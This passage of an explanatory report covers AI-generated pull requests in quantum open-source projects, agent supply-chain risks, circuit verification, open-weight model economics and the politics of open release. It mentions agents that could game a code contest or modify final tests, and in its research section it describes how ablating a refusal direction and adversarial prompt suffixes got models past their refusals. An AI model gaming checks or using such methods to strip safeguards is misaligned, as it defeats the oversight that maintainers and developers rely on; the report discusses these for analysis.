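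Funding is uncertain as well. The Quantum Insider's *The Young And The Relentless* reports that nearly 40 percent of respondents to the Foundation's previous survey said they were not paid for their work. The episode notes to The New Quantum Era's *Quantum Open Source with Will Zeng and Ziyaad Bhorat* cite IBM's cuts to its Qiskit team as a sign that corporate support can be fragile too.

The hackathon gives some direct evidence of a growing workload. Five of the ten maintainers who responded after the 2026 event said it had brought more work than they expected, compared with none of eight in 2023, two of seven in 2024 and four of 14 in 2025. With samples this small, chance alone would produce an increase at least as large as the one from 2025 to 2026 about one time in four, even if the true rate had stayed the same. The rise since 2023 is harder to attribute to chance, but the event also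 changed in other ways over those years.

The maintainers said they spent time explaining why they had rejected poor submissions and finding out how contributors had used AI, even when the code was acceptable. One compared the job to talking to an AI tool through GitHub. The rewards may attract hurried work. Unitary Foundation's *unitaryHACK26* (2026) reports that the 2025 event paid more than $19,000 for 172 tasks, or roughly $110 each. In 2026 the organisers introduced an AI policy and limited each participant to four open pull requests (proposed changes awaiting a maintainer's decision).

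Larger studies of open source in general suggest the same. Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, examined 294 widely used projects and found that pull requests increased in 2025 while the share that maintainers accepted fell. For people who contributed only once, the acceptance rate was 18 percent below what a statistical model predicted from earlier trends. The model can't separate AI's effect from the effects of other changes that year. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, counted only submissions that maintainers had labelled "slop", meaning low-quality AI output. These rose from 62 in January 2026 to 335 in July, but they came from 76 of the 10,000 projects searched, and two projects accounted for 42 percent of them. Either the problem is concentrated in a few projects or most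 maintainers close bad submissions without labelling them.

Maintainers can protect themselves by restricting who may contribute, but they need newcomers to replace them. People often learn a project by fixing small problems and discussing the fixes with a maintainer. AI agents can now do much of that introductory work. Li and colleagues cite a randomised study in which developers who learned an unfamiliar Python library with AI help later scored lower on comprehension and debugging. Weaker learning of this kind would affect quantum projects strongly, because reviewers need to know both programming and physics.

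### Malicious packages and paid hardware

An AI agent working on a quantum project may be able to install software packages, edit the scripts that run the project's tests, and use an account that pays for time on a quantum computer. An attacker can upload a malicious package to a public registry and wait for an agent to install it, or hide instructions in a bug report or web page that the agent will read. Li and colleagues take their examples from general software and describe these risks as largely the same for any automated contributor.

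Access to quantum hardware also creates a financial risk, even without an attacker. An agent that keeps resubmitting a failing job runs up charges with every attempt.

Human contributors can be a threat too. One commenter quoted by Afroz and colleagues warned that people were building realistic GitHub profiles in order to attack software supply chains by slipping harmful code into packages that many other programs use. This single remark does not show how common the practice is, but a project with one maintainer has only one person for an attacker to fool. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Quantum Computing & AI* (2026), a security reviewer may not understand the quantum theory behind a piece of code, while a quantum researcher may not know how to think like an attacker. Code that steals passwords looks much the same in any field, but a reviewer could take a deliberately altered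 gate angle for an honest mistake.

Li and colleagues recommend running agents in isolated environments with only the permissions each task requires. A maintainer should approve any new package or change to the tests, and the project should enforce spending and retry limits that the agent cannot alter. The spending limit is the easiest of these safeguards to rely on because it works when nobody is watching, while approvals take more of the maintainers' time.

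### Better checks and their limits

Equivalence checking can take over some of the review when a compiler or an AI agent shortens a circuit. A program joins the original circuit to the reverse of the new one and tests whether the combination leaves every input unchanged. If it does, the two circuits perform the same computation. Some checkers avoid tracking every amplitude by turning the circuits into diagrams and simplifying them with fixed rules, which works well when the two circuits have a similar structure.

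In the worst case, the work of checking a rewritten circuit against the original still grows exponentially. The Unitary Foundation's ucc compiler project tested three checkers on random Clifford circuits, and none finished at 50 qubits in the settings tried. The developers projected that one 100-qubit check would take well over a day on a 96-core machine. A table-based method like Stim's handles those circuits quickly, so developers have to match the checker to the circuit. A checker confirms only that the rewriting preserved the original, so it won't catch the error if an agent starts with the wrong circuit.

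Proof assistants offer stronger guarantees. Lean, one of the best known, accepts a proof only if a small trusted program can verify every step. *End-to-End Formalization of Quantum Error Correction* (Ehatamm, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to prove the distance of error-correcting codes. A code's distance is the smallest number of physical qubits on which errors can change the stored information without being detected. Proving that a 90-qubit code has a distance of at least 10 means showing that no combination of errors on nine or fewer qubits can do this. With three basic kinds of error per qubit, there are about 14 quadrillion such combinations.

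Their software, Lean-QEC, converts the question into a long true-or-false formula that has a solution only if a harmful combination exists, so it doesn't have to check the combinations one by one. A separate program finds that there is no solution and produces a certificate, which Lean then checks. This worked for a 90-qubit code, and the method reached 144 qubits when part of the work ran outside Lean's trusted core. It will not scale indefinitely. *Quantum error-correcting code parameters, checkable by a certificate of provable size* (2026) notes that even approximating the distance is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case.

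A proof also covers only what someone has formally described in Lean. The open-source circuit optimiser tzap has Lean proofs for its core routines, but its developers change the newer routines faster than they can update the formal description. AI can help write the missing proofs. The best of four models tested scored about 60 out of 100 on two sets of quantum theorems, and models did better when they could reuse a library of verified results.

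The Unitary Foundation's QEC Challenge shows how checks that take less computation can mislead. In this public contest, modelled on one to improve a quantum attack on cryptography, people and AI agents submit new error-correcting codes. Automated checks then search for a small error that the code fails to detect. Finding one that affects six qubits proves that the code's distance is at most six, but finding none proves very little, because the search may have missed it. An agent that tries many codes and keeps those with the best scores could therefore end up selecting codes whose weaknesses are hard to find. Li and colleagues want the contest to distinguish codes that have survived the search from codes with a proven distance, and the final tests to be kept where agents cannot modify them.

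They also propose that contributors explain what a change is for, supply evidence that others can reproduce, and record which AI tools they used. A bug report should include an example that triggers the bug. Automated checks would run before a maintainer reviewed a submission. These rules should filter out careless submissions, but an AI model can make the same mistake about a problem in both its code and its test, in which case the faulty code will pass.

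The disclosure rule is even weaker. Raskin and colleagues found that authors had disclosed AI use in only 14 percent of the submissions marked as slop. In quantum projects, the median disclosure rate in 2026 was 0.43 percent of all pull requests, although only three of the 11 projects asked for disclosure. Li and colleagues have not yet tested whether their rules reduce review time, but they suggest a helpful comparison of the same agent's work on the same tasks with and without an equivalence checker.

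### Do many eyes make quantum code safe?

Open-source developers have a saying that with enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow. This is reasonable for much of quantum software, because most of its bugs are ordinary programming errors. *Cross-Ecosystem Bug Classification in Quantum Software* (2026) classed 67 percent of Qiskit's bugs as ordinary and 27 percent as specifically quantum, and found almost the same split across 11 other repositories. A good programmer who knows no physics can find many of the ordinary bugs, but far fewer people can recognise the quantum ones.

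Song and colleagues give the best evidence of what those few people miss. Their AI agent, QuSema, reads a library's source code in small pieces, compares each with the documentation and the underlying mathematics, and writes a test for anything that looks wrong. They ran it on roughly 69,000 lines of Qiskit and 72,000 lines of PennyLane and stopped when they had 40 previously unknown bugs, all of which the maintainers confirmed. Thirty of the bugs gave wrong results without an error message. In one case, PennyLane treated two descriptions of the same mathematical object as equal, but multiplying by them gave different answers because the user had listed their parts in a different order.

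Older automated methods would have missed five of the silent bugs. These methods compare two libraries, or two versions of a circuit that should behave identically. Neither comparison can detect a bug in a function that exists in only one library if the bug leaves the circuit's behaviour unchanged.

Hundreds of contributors had not found these bugs in two of the field's most popular libraries. Because the code was public, an outside team could look for them without asking permission. The study did not examine closed quantum software, so it can't show whether open or closed software has more bugs. It does suggest that AI can do some of the expert code review that quantum projects lack, and fairly cheaply. On a test with 20 known silent bugs, QuSema found about 15 on average using an inexpensive DeepSeek model, at an estimated $99 for the whole test. Anthropic's general coding agent, Claude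 Code, found eight for $173.

QuSema's reports also included a working example and the exact cause of the bug, which maintainers say they want from contributors. Someone still had to write and review the fixes. After fixing one of the bugs, a Qiskit maintainer asked the researchers whether they would consider submitting some of the other fixes themselves.

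## What do users gain from open AI models?

Low prices are the best-documented benefit of open-weight models. Searching Qiskit and PennyLane for bugs with QuSema was cheap, partly because it used a model from DeepSeek, which releases its weights. People can also run open-weight models privately, adapt them, keep using them after a supplier withdraws, and study how they work inside. These benefits are harder to measure, and CFG notes that few studies have looked at the economic effects of open-weight models.

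### Why open-weight models are cheaper

Most businesses that use a large open-weight model rent it from a hosting company and pay for each token, a word fragment that the model reads or writes. Any company with enough hardware can host an open-weight model, but only the developer and its partners can host a closed one. Nagle and Yue (2025) studied prices on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of models, in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3 there and competed on price. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had five listings, all at the same price, presumably because Anthropic set it.

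In summer 2025, customers paid an average of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23, or 87 percent less, for open ones. Some of this gap reflects quality, since open models scored about 10 percent lower on a test of graduate-level science. But when Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) compared models with similar test scores in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, the open ones were still about 90 percent cheaper.

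Competition between hosts probably explains only part of why open models have low prices. Nagle and Yue found only a weak correlation (−0.23) between the number of hosts and an open model's price. Hosts also don't have to recover the cost of training the model, as a closed model's developer does, and that cost can reach hundreds of millions of dollars. Low prices therefore depend on companies willing to train models and give them away. Nagle and Yue call these companies' motives a puzzle, but some are easy to guess. Amazon, for example, can give away a model and still earn money from customers who want Amazon to host it.

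### What a solved task costs

Amazon released an open-weight coding model, Ergo, on December 1, 2026. Two days later, *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed nine providers, and the cheapest charged 10 percent less than Amazon.

Amazon (2026) tested its open-weights model Ergo on software tasks from its own businesses that it had kept out of the training data. Ergo solved 65.4 percent of them on the first attempt, at an average cost of $1.41 per task, while Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 5.5 solved 85.3 percent. Amazon puts Ergo's cost at a tenth of Opus's, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026).

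A model that succeeds with probability *p* needs 1/*p* attempts on average. If an attempt costs *c* and checking the result costs *r*, each solved task costs (*c* + *r*)/*p*. With free checking, that comes to $2.16 for Ergo and $16.53 for Opus, nearly eight times as much. Checking costs change the comparison considerably:

| Cost of checking one attempt | Ergo, per solved task | Opus 5.5, per solved task |
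|---|---|---|
| $0 | $2 | $17 |
| $10 | $17 | $28 |
| $40 | $63 | $63 |
| $100 | $155 | $134 |

Ergo is much cheaper than Opus when automated tests can check the work, but Opus is probably better value if a programmer has to spend an hour reading each attempt.

The formula assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, but some tasks will be too hard for Ergo however often it tries. A company could instead try every task with Ergo first and pass only the failures to Opus. That would cost about $6.29 per task on average ($1.41 plus 34.6 percent of $14.10) and should solve at least as many tasks as Opus alone. The cost would be somewhat higher if the tasks Ergo fails are also the ones that take Opus longest, and the company would still need a reliable way to detect Ergo's failures.

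The gap between the two models also depends on the task. On Amazon's private set of very long tasks, Ergo scored 20.5 percent and Opus 60.1 percent. On the public coding test DeepSWE, Ergo led slightly, 74.2 percent to 71.3 percent. Another open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 77.9 percent on DeepSWE but trailed Opus by almost 27 points on Amazon's private coding test. Public tests may overstate some open models' abilities, perhaps because developers train on similar problems. Amazon isn't a neutral judge, though, since it makes Ergo and has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic.

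A small independent comparison, *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, also found Ergo cheaper but less thorough than Opus. Bien had each model prepare a web page for the same podcast episode. Ergo cost between $0.21 and $0.35 and produced 20 verified links, while Opus cost $1.04 and produced 32. Opus also asked before including a personal topic about the guest, while Ergo included it without asking. Bien thought such differences justified the higher price for that job.

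### How much are the savings worth?

Economists' estimates of the value of free software depend heavily on what they assume people would do without it. *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou, gives the best-known estimate. According to The Stack, it values widely used open-source software at $4.15 billion to those who supply it and up to $8.8 trillion to those who use it. The smaller figure is roughly what it would cost to write the software once. The larger one assumes that every company using a program would have to write its own copy, so it counts the same code again for each company.

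Many companies would buy a replacement rather than rebuild the software themselves. openpath.quest's *questioning the value of open source software* makes this objection, and points out that Hoffmann and colleagues also considered buying but based their headline figure on the cost of rebuilding. Assuming that companies would rebuild would be even less realistic for AI, because hardly any company would train its own large model if it could rent a closed one. Open models also need expensive chips for every request, while most free code costs very little to run. A code library can stay useful for years, but the ten leading models in Demirer and colleagues' data from December 2025 had not existed ten months earlier.

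Nagle and Yue estimated how much more users of open models would have paid in 2025 if they had switched to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. Scaled up to the whole market, the difference was $350 million to $1.23 billion a year.

The researchers got a much larger figure when they estimated what users of closed models could have saved. For each closed model in each week of the summer, they looked for an open model that was cheaper and scored higher on a benchmark. If there was one, they calculated spending as if all of the closed model's use had moved to it. Spending would have fallen by 57 to 80 percent, depending on the benchmark and how they chose among the open models. They applied a middle figure of 70.6 percent to an estimated market of $35.1 billion and got a possible saving of $24.8 billion a year.

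Nagle and Yue acknowledge that this $24.8 billion figure is rough. OpenRouter handled less than 1 percent of the market. The market estimate began with $8.6 billion for the first half of 2025 and assumed exponential growth, so about three quarters of it was a projection. The calculation also assumes that customers care only about price and benchmark scores, but a company may reasonably pay more for reliability, legal accountability or a model that already works with its instructions. Other customers may be mistaken, like the people Nagle and Yue met who believed that using an open model would expose their data to competitors. Some users could also have saved money by moving to a newer closed model.

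The range of $350 million to $1.23 billion is a better guide to what users gained from lower hosting prices, but it leaves out models that people run themselves, fine-tuned models, and any pressure that open models put on closed models' prices. Nagle is affiliated with the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software, but the method is clear enough for readers to judge it.

### Who uses open-weight models?

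In mid-2025, open models accounted for about 20 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter and 4 percent of the revenue. By June 2026 their share of tokens had risen to 69.1 percent, according to the investor Tunguz. Asplund (2026) reports in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that Chinese open models, which had only a small share before March, account for more than half of all use.

Lower prices alone probably don't explain the change. *State of AI* (2026), an earlier analysis of OpenRouter data, found that models costing 10 percent less were used only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more. But cheaper models are often worse, which hides part of the effect of price. When Demirer and colleagues compared companies hosting the same model, a 10 percent price cut increased use by slightly more than 10 percent. People seem to care about price when quality is equal, so better open models may have mattered as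 much as cheap ones. Tunguz also saw use of open models jump after new releases.

OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market. It processed little more than 100 trillion tokens in all of 2025. The hosting company Together AI says it handles more than 400 trillion a month, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*. A share of tokens is also a poor measure of the value of the work.

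Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. They counted each user at most once a day per model. For most comparisons they ignored downloads of models more than a year old, because automated software keeps downloading old models that hardly anyone uses. Among models created in the last year of the data, Chinese developers had 17.1 percent of downloads and American developers had 15.8 percent. Unaffiliated individuals, many of whom had adapted company models, had 33.8 percent.

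These figures don't measure how much people use a model after downloading it. A hospital might use one downloaded model all year, while a hobbyist might try ten and delete them the same evening.

### Running a model privately

Someone who runs a model on their own computer doesn't have to send their text to anyone. This matters to a law firm with confidential documents, or a hospital whose rules forbid sending patient records to an outside company. Many people seem to want local models. In the final year Longpre and colleagues studied, the most downloaded source, with 16.4 percent of downloads, was a community that repackages models for LM Studio, a program that runs them on personal computers.

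The largest models need expensive hardware to run privately. Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights, according to *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads* (Gillin, 2026). It uses only 55 billion of them for each token, which saves computation, but the machine normally has to keep all of them in memory. In a compressed format that several hosts use, each weight takes up half a byte, so the model needs 550 gigabytes. Eight Nvidia H100 chips have a total of 640 gigabytes of memory and cost about $200,000 at the early-2025 prices that Solaiman and colleagues used. The same money would pay for roughly 140,000 tasks at Amazon's average of $1.41 per task, and a private server would also need electricity and staff.

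A company that mainly wants low prices is therefore usually better off renting, but it then has to trust the host with its data, much as it would trust the developer of a closed model. Closed providers can also promise by contract not to keep or read a customer's text, which is enough for many businesses. A company that runs a model on its own machine does not have to rely on such a promise.

### Adapting a model to a language or trade

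A company that has a model's weights can fine-tune it on its own documents or on a language the original developer neglected. *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) describes closed models as often too expensive for companies in low-income countries and badly suited to their needs. AI Singapore, a national research programme, built its SEA-LION models by further training models from Google and Meta on Southeast Asian languages. It didn't have to pay for the original training, which is by far the most expensive part.

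Some closed developers offer fine-tuning too, but they decide which models and methods customers may use, and customers can't move the result to another host. With an open model, volunteers and small companies can share their adaptations. Longpre and colleagues describe a growing group of developers who do this or who compress models to run on cheaper machines.

It is less clear how much adaptation improves a model. A new general model may do better than last year's specialised one, and specialists then have to repeat the adaptation. The improvement is also harder to measure when developers don't disclose their training data. A hospital, for example, can't tell whether that data included the medical questions used to test the model, and if it did, a high score might mean very little. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed, available training data accounted for 79.3 percent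 of downloads in 2022 but only 39 percent in 2025.

### Keeping a model when a supplier withdraws

Many companies would have trouble if their AI supplier suddenly cut them off. Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of firms used a single model in any given month, and most of those that used several still sent over 90 percent of their work to one. When Anthropic disabled two models under the US directive in June 2026, anyone who relied on them had to find a replacement.

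A company that uses an open-weight model through a host can switch hosts and keep the same model, so it should not need to rewrite its instructions. The switch may still cause small problems, because hosts can run the same model differently. Of the companies offering Ergo, one accepts about 262,000 tokens at a time and others accept more than a million. Several also compress the weights, which can slightly change the answers.

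Licences can also limit the choice of hosts. Companies with annual revenue above $20 million need a separate agreement with Amazon before they can sell access to Ergo. A customer with its own hardware can avoid this problem by saving a copy, but nobody has to improve that copy, and it may soon fall behind newer models.

### Research that needs the weights

Some experiments require researchers to measure or change what happens inside a model. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi, Oscar Obeso and colleagues studied how models refuse harmful requests. They gave each model harmful and harmless instructions and recorded its activations, the lists of numbers it calculates between its layers. They averaged the activations for each group of instructions and subtracted one average from the other. The result was a direction, **r**, which they scaled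 to length one.

The researchers then removed this direction while the model was running, replacing each activation **x** with **x** − (**x** · **r**)**r**. Across 13 open-weight chat models, this largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, while adding the direction made them refuse harmless ones. The experiment showed that refusal depended on something surprisingly simple, and it also gave people an easy way to remove it. Outsiders couldn't have done this through an ordinary app or API, which returns only text.

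Research on open models can also reveal weaknesses in closed ones. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou, Zifan Wang and colleagues used the weights of open models to calculate which changes to a prompt would make a harmful answer more likely. They repeated this until they had strings of apparent nonsense that got past the models' refusals. Some of these strings also worked on closed models, including ChatGPT, even though the researchers had never seen those models' weights.

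Developers of closed models can do both kinds of experiment on their own models, and some do. Keeping the weights private mainly prevents other scientists from doing such research or checking the developer's results. Those scientists can study open models instead, but their findings may not apply to the most capable closed models, which may work differently.

### Could controlled access give the same benefits?

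A developer can offer more than ordinary API access without releasing a model. Under structured access, it keeps the weights on its own machines and lets approved people run particular experiments or fine-tune the model there. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American research project, already lets scientists read and alter the activations of large open models remotely. A closed developer could offer a similar service, and Arditi and colleagues could have run their experiment on it.

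If developers gave researchers detailed access to the activations of closed models, this could replace much of what researchers gain from open weights, provided the developer approved their projects and did not control what they published. A developer might still refuse because such access could help competitors copy its model. Researchers would also be unable to repeat their experiments once the developer retired the model, just as physicists who had used custom pulses on IBM's quantum computers can no longer repeat theirs.

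Structured access could also meet many fine-tuning needs, and strict contracts could satisfy many customers who care about privacy. Structured access offers less to users who worry about losing access to a model. A developer could promise to keep a model running for ten years, but a government order could still force it to break that promise.

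## Does open release spread power?

A company that can withdraw an AI model has some power over everyone who relies on it. Many supporters of open-weight models consider this power the best reason to release them. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power, according to a summary of an MIT Technology Review article (*Media Monitor*, 2026).

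### Copies that nobody can revoke

If people come to need AI to run a business, do research or defend a computer network, whoever controls the best models can set the price, limit what people may ask and refuse them access. When only a few companies have such models, a customer who objects has few alternatives, and a government can control millions of users by giving orders to those companies. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer escapes this control because nobody can take the copy back.

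Open models can also protect people who never download one. A closed developer that doubles its prices or bans a legitimate line of research may lose customers to an open model, which gives it a reason to treat them well. The open model has to be good enough that customers would switch, but it doesn't have to be the best. According to *Media Monitor*, closed models hold the top eight places on a ranking by Artificial Analysis, and open ones trail by only a few months. That gap probably matters little to most businesses but could matter a great deal in a conflict between two states, so open models limit military power less than they limit market power.

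Konwinski (2026) makes one of the strongest versions of the argument in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. Konwinski, who co-founded the software company Databricks, accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, but he objects that centralising access has become the default answer without much scrutiny. His example is a policy under which Anthropic could silently give worse answers to users who appeared to be training competing models. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski says the company was wrong to assume the decision was its own to make. His argument applies even if the people running AI companies are thoughtful and well-meaning, as he thinks many are, because outsiders still cannot overrule them.

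Some governments worry about the same dependence. The UK is assessing how losing access to leading American models would affect its economy and security, according to Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* The review is partly a response to the June 2026 US order that cut off hosted models.

*Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, an essay in the Journal of Democracy, calls open-weight models the one thing that lets activists fight authoritarianism. That seems too strong, since the secret police can download the same models and have far more computers to run them on. But the police could probably get a capable model even without open release, whereas an activist who uses a hosted model has to trust a company with questions that might lead to an arrest.

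### The July 2026 letter

On July 24, 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and groups took up the argument in an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). The release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American ones, had prompted talk in Washington of restrictions. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promoted the letter in his first post on X. He argues that open models strengthen cybersecurity and speed up innovation, according to *Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM among companies endorsing open-weight AI models* (Combs, 2026).

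The signatories write mostly about economic power. They argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure and leaves critical technology with a few providers. They say open weights create competition among developers, chipmakers and cloud companies, and keep customers from being locked in to one supplier. They accept that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". They also ask for startups and researchers to get more access to computing power, which suggests they don't think free weights are enough.

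They also want the United States to stay ahead of other countries. That goal is hard to reconcile with the case for spreading power, because people in China can download an American open-weight model as easily as people in the United States can.

OpenAI signed the letter from Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta backing open AI after it was published, so reports differ on whether OpenAI signed. *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026) listed OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as the biggest absentees on the first day. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* appeared a day later. Anthropic never joined, but by August 3 more than 270 organisations had, according to Microsoft, whose list includes OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX.

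### The case against relying on open weights

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, shares some of the worry about power. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026) reports that, months before he replied to the letter, he was uncomfortable with how power in the AI industry had become concentrated "overnight" and by accident. In his reply, Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, he denies ever having advocated a ban and calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also agrees that they widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses.

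Amodei doubts that open weights do much about the cause of concentrated power. AI models improve fairly predictably with more computing power for training, so the organisations with the most chips tend to have the best models. In an August post on X, Amodei argued that open weights help somewhat but mainly shift power towards those with the most computing power, roughly the leading labs and perhaps the hardware companies.

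He is more worried about authoritarian governments. If China trained a model more powerful than any American one and gave it only to its army and security services, it would make no difference whether other Chinese models were open. An open American model would help outsiders only if it were nearly as powerful, and they would still need the computers to run it.

Wide access can also give individuals power that others can't check. Someone who can make a dangerous virus has power over everybody nearby, and Amodei fears that AI will make attacks with such viruses easier long before it makes defence against them easy. *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) warns democracies against trying to beat China at centralising AI, but concedes that nobody can responsibly give an unverified stranger real help with making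 a pathogen.

Seger's earlier work was cautious for the same reason. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), which she co-wrote, argued that some future models might be too dangerous to open, and that people can benefit from a system without using it themselves. For example, a designated user could run a drug-discovery system that might otherwise help someone find new toxins, and anyone in need could have the resulting medicines. This would spread the health benefits, but the designated user would still choose which diseases to work on.

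Amodei would rather limit powerful companies through public rules. He compares fair institutions to courts, which can feel elitist but protect vulnerable people better than mob justice. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He notes that SB 53, a California safety law Anthropic supported, exempts companies below a $500 million threshold.

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, replies that a testing agency would create long queues and that Anthropic wants rules only it can easily meet. As he describes the disagreement, Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while he himself thinks it is "too powerful to centralize". Kahn answers that San Francisco has over 3,000 restaurants despite food-safety rules. The comparison shows that regulation can coexist with competition, but opening a restaurant costs far less than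 training a leading model, so AI has much less competition to lose.

Exempting small companies deals with much of Sacks's complaint about compliance costs, but it doesn't limit the tester's power. If failing a test blocked a release, officials would decide which models the public could keep, and a government could easily block a model for political reasons. Clear published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce that danger. Without some such test, though, developers make that decision for everyone, and a release can't be undone.

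### Who profits from each position

Nvidia benefits when many companies run AI models because they all need chips. It would probably rather sell to thousands of them than to a few labs that can bargain hard or, like Google, design their own chips. Siegler points out that Nvidia's support for openness doesn't extend to CUDA, the software programmers use to run calculations on its chips. Microsoft rents out computers for running all sorts of models, although it also owns about a quarter of OpenAI. Meta signed the letter after spending heavily to move away from open weights.

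Anthropic earns most of its money from paid access, and good free models threaten that income, which Kahn put at an annual rate of $65 billion in August 2026. Anthropic also wants tighter limits on selling chips to China and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's answers. Both measures would hold back its Chinese competitors. Amodei replies that he opposes a ban on Chinese open models even though it would protect American companies, and that the testing rules he favours would slow the leading labs most.

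OpenAI's and Google's signatures are harder to explain, because Constantin expected closed labs to gain from a crackdown. But both companies also publish some open-weight models, and the letter doesn't commit them to releasing anything, so they gave up little by signing.

These interests fit Amodei's claim about where power would go, though they don't show which arguments are right. If models become free, customers still have to pay for chips and cloud computing, which several of the main signatories sell. Critics outside the industry find both camps unconvincing. Scott (2026) argues in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* that two seemingly contradictory letters from the industry point towards the same future.

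### Using, changing and building models

People mean different things by "spreading power". *Democratising AI* (Seger et al., 2023) distinguishes wider use of AI from wider development, wider sharing of profits and wider participation in governing it. For open-weight models, it also helps to separate the power to change an existing model from the power to decide what the next one will be.

Open weights spread use the most, although the largest models still need expensive machines. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). Even at half a byte each, they take up 1,400 gigabytes. Holding them in memory would require 18 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $450,000 in total at early-2025 prices. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B has about a hundredth as many weights and needs only 14 gigabytes, so it can run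 on a good laptop.

Most people will rent the larger model instead, and they will benefit from being able to switch hosts rather than having only one supplier. But a government could order every host in the country to drop a model, and then only people with their own copy and enough hardware could keep using it. Copies that can't be revoked therefore protect a university with a computing centre much better than they protect an ordinary user, unless a small model is enough for that user's needs.

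Open weights also let far more people change a model. Ukraine chose Google's open-weight Gemma as the basis for a national language model. The Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026) uses this case to show that a country can control how it adapts AI without training a leading model itself. Ukraine can decide how its version handles Ukrainian law or military vocabulary, and Google can't withdraw it. However, fine-tuning mostly builds on abilities the model gained in its original training, which Ukraine had no say in.

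Control over future models has spread very little. Training a new leading model costs billions of dollars, according to Konwinski, and universities can hardly take part. When a company abandons an open-source program, volunteers can copy the code and continue developing it. Armilla's *The AI Market Will Not Belong to Five Models* argues that people who copy a model can often only fine-tune, compress or rename it, because almost nobody can afford another full training run.

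Publishers also change their minds about openness without giving users a vote. RedMonk (2026) tracks 96 models, 51 percent of them open in some form, and finds that several companies have switched between open and closed releases from one version to another. OpenAI went from the open GPT-2 to the closed GPT-3 and later released the open-weight gpt-oss. Meta followed its open-weight Llama with the closed Muse Spark, then promised to open it but had not done so by September 2026.

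Konwinski proposes a research commons, funded by governments, donors and companies, where scientists from many institutions could use leading-scale computing power without joining a private lab. He admits it could not match the largest labs' budgets, but thinks having less money could push researchers towards methods those labs overlook. The commons would give more people influence over what gets built, though someone would still have to decide whose experiments could use the computers. It would spread that influence further if it released open-source AI, not only weights. James Landay argues for open-source models in Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026).

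### Do Chinese models spread power or move it?

Lambert's timeline of key open-weight models has four entries for 2023, all from Meta or the French company Mistral. Nine of the ten entries from January 2025 to August 2026 are Chinese, and the other is OpenAI's gpt-oss. The timeline reflects one researcher's judgement and ends before Amazon released Ergo in December, but it shows how much the supply of open models has shifted toward Chinese developers.

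A European company that replaces a hosted American model with a downloaded Chinese one becomes more independent. However, the Chinese developer chose the training data, which may affect how the model handles political subjects, and a user who can't see that data will have trouble finding every effect. The developer can also keep its next version closed or change the licence, as Moonshot did when it released Kimi K3 under stricter terms than its predecessor.

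The nine Chinese entries come from five companies, so a user who dislikes one developer's terms can turn to another. But all five are subject to the Chinese government, which could change its policy for all of them at once. Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, sees openness as a way for China to spread its technology across world markets. Chinese open models therefore let many people use and modify AI, while control over future open models has largely moved from a few American companies to a few Chinese ones. Users outside both countries are still better off with two groups of suppliers than with one, especially when they can keep the models they have downloaded.

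The American government also influences whether open release spreads power. Amodei wants it to keep advanced chips out of China because he thinks Chinese developers can't overtake American ones without them. If that worked, it would also slow the Chinese companies that publish most of the leading open-weight models, and American closed labs would face less competition. Amodei would presumably accept this to prevent an authoritarian state from gaining permanent military superiority. Someone who fears American companies more than Chinese military power could reasonably disagree, but the choice would be easier if there were more American open-weight models.

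### Who gets time on a quantum computer?

Irrevocable copies spread much less power in quantum computing than in AI, because a researcher with a permanent copy of Qiskit still depends on the companies that own the quantum computers. Open quantum software has mostly spread the opportunity to learn.

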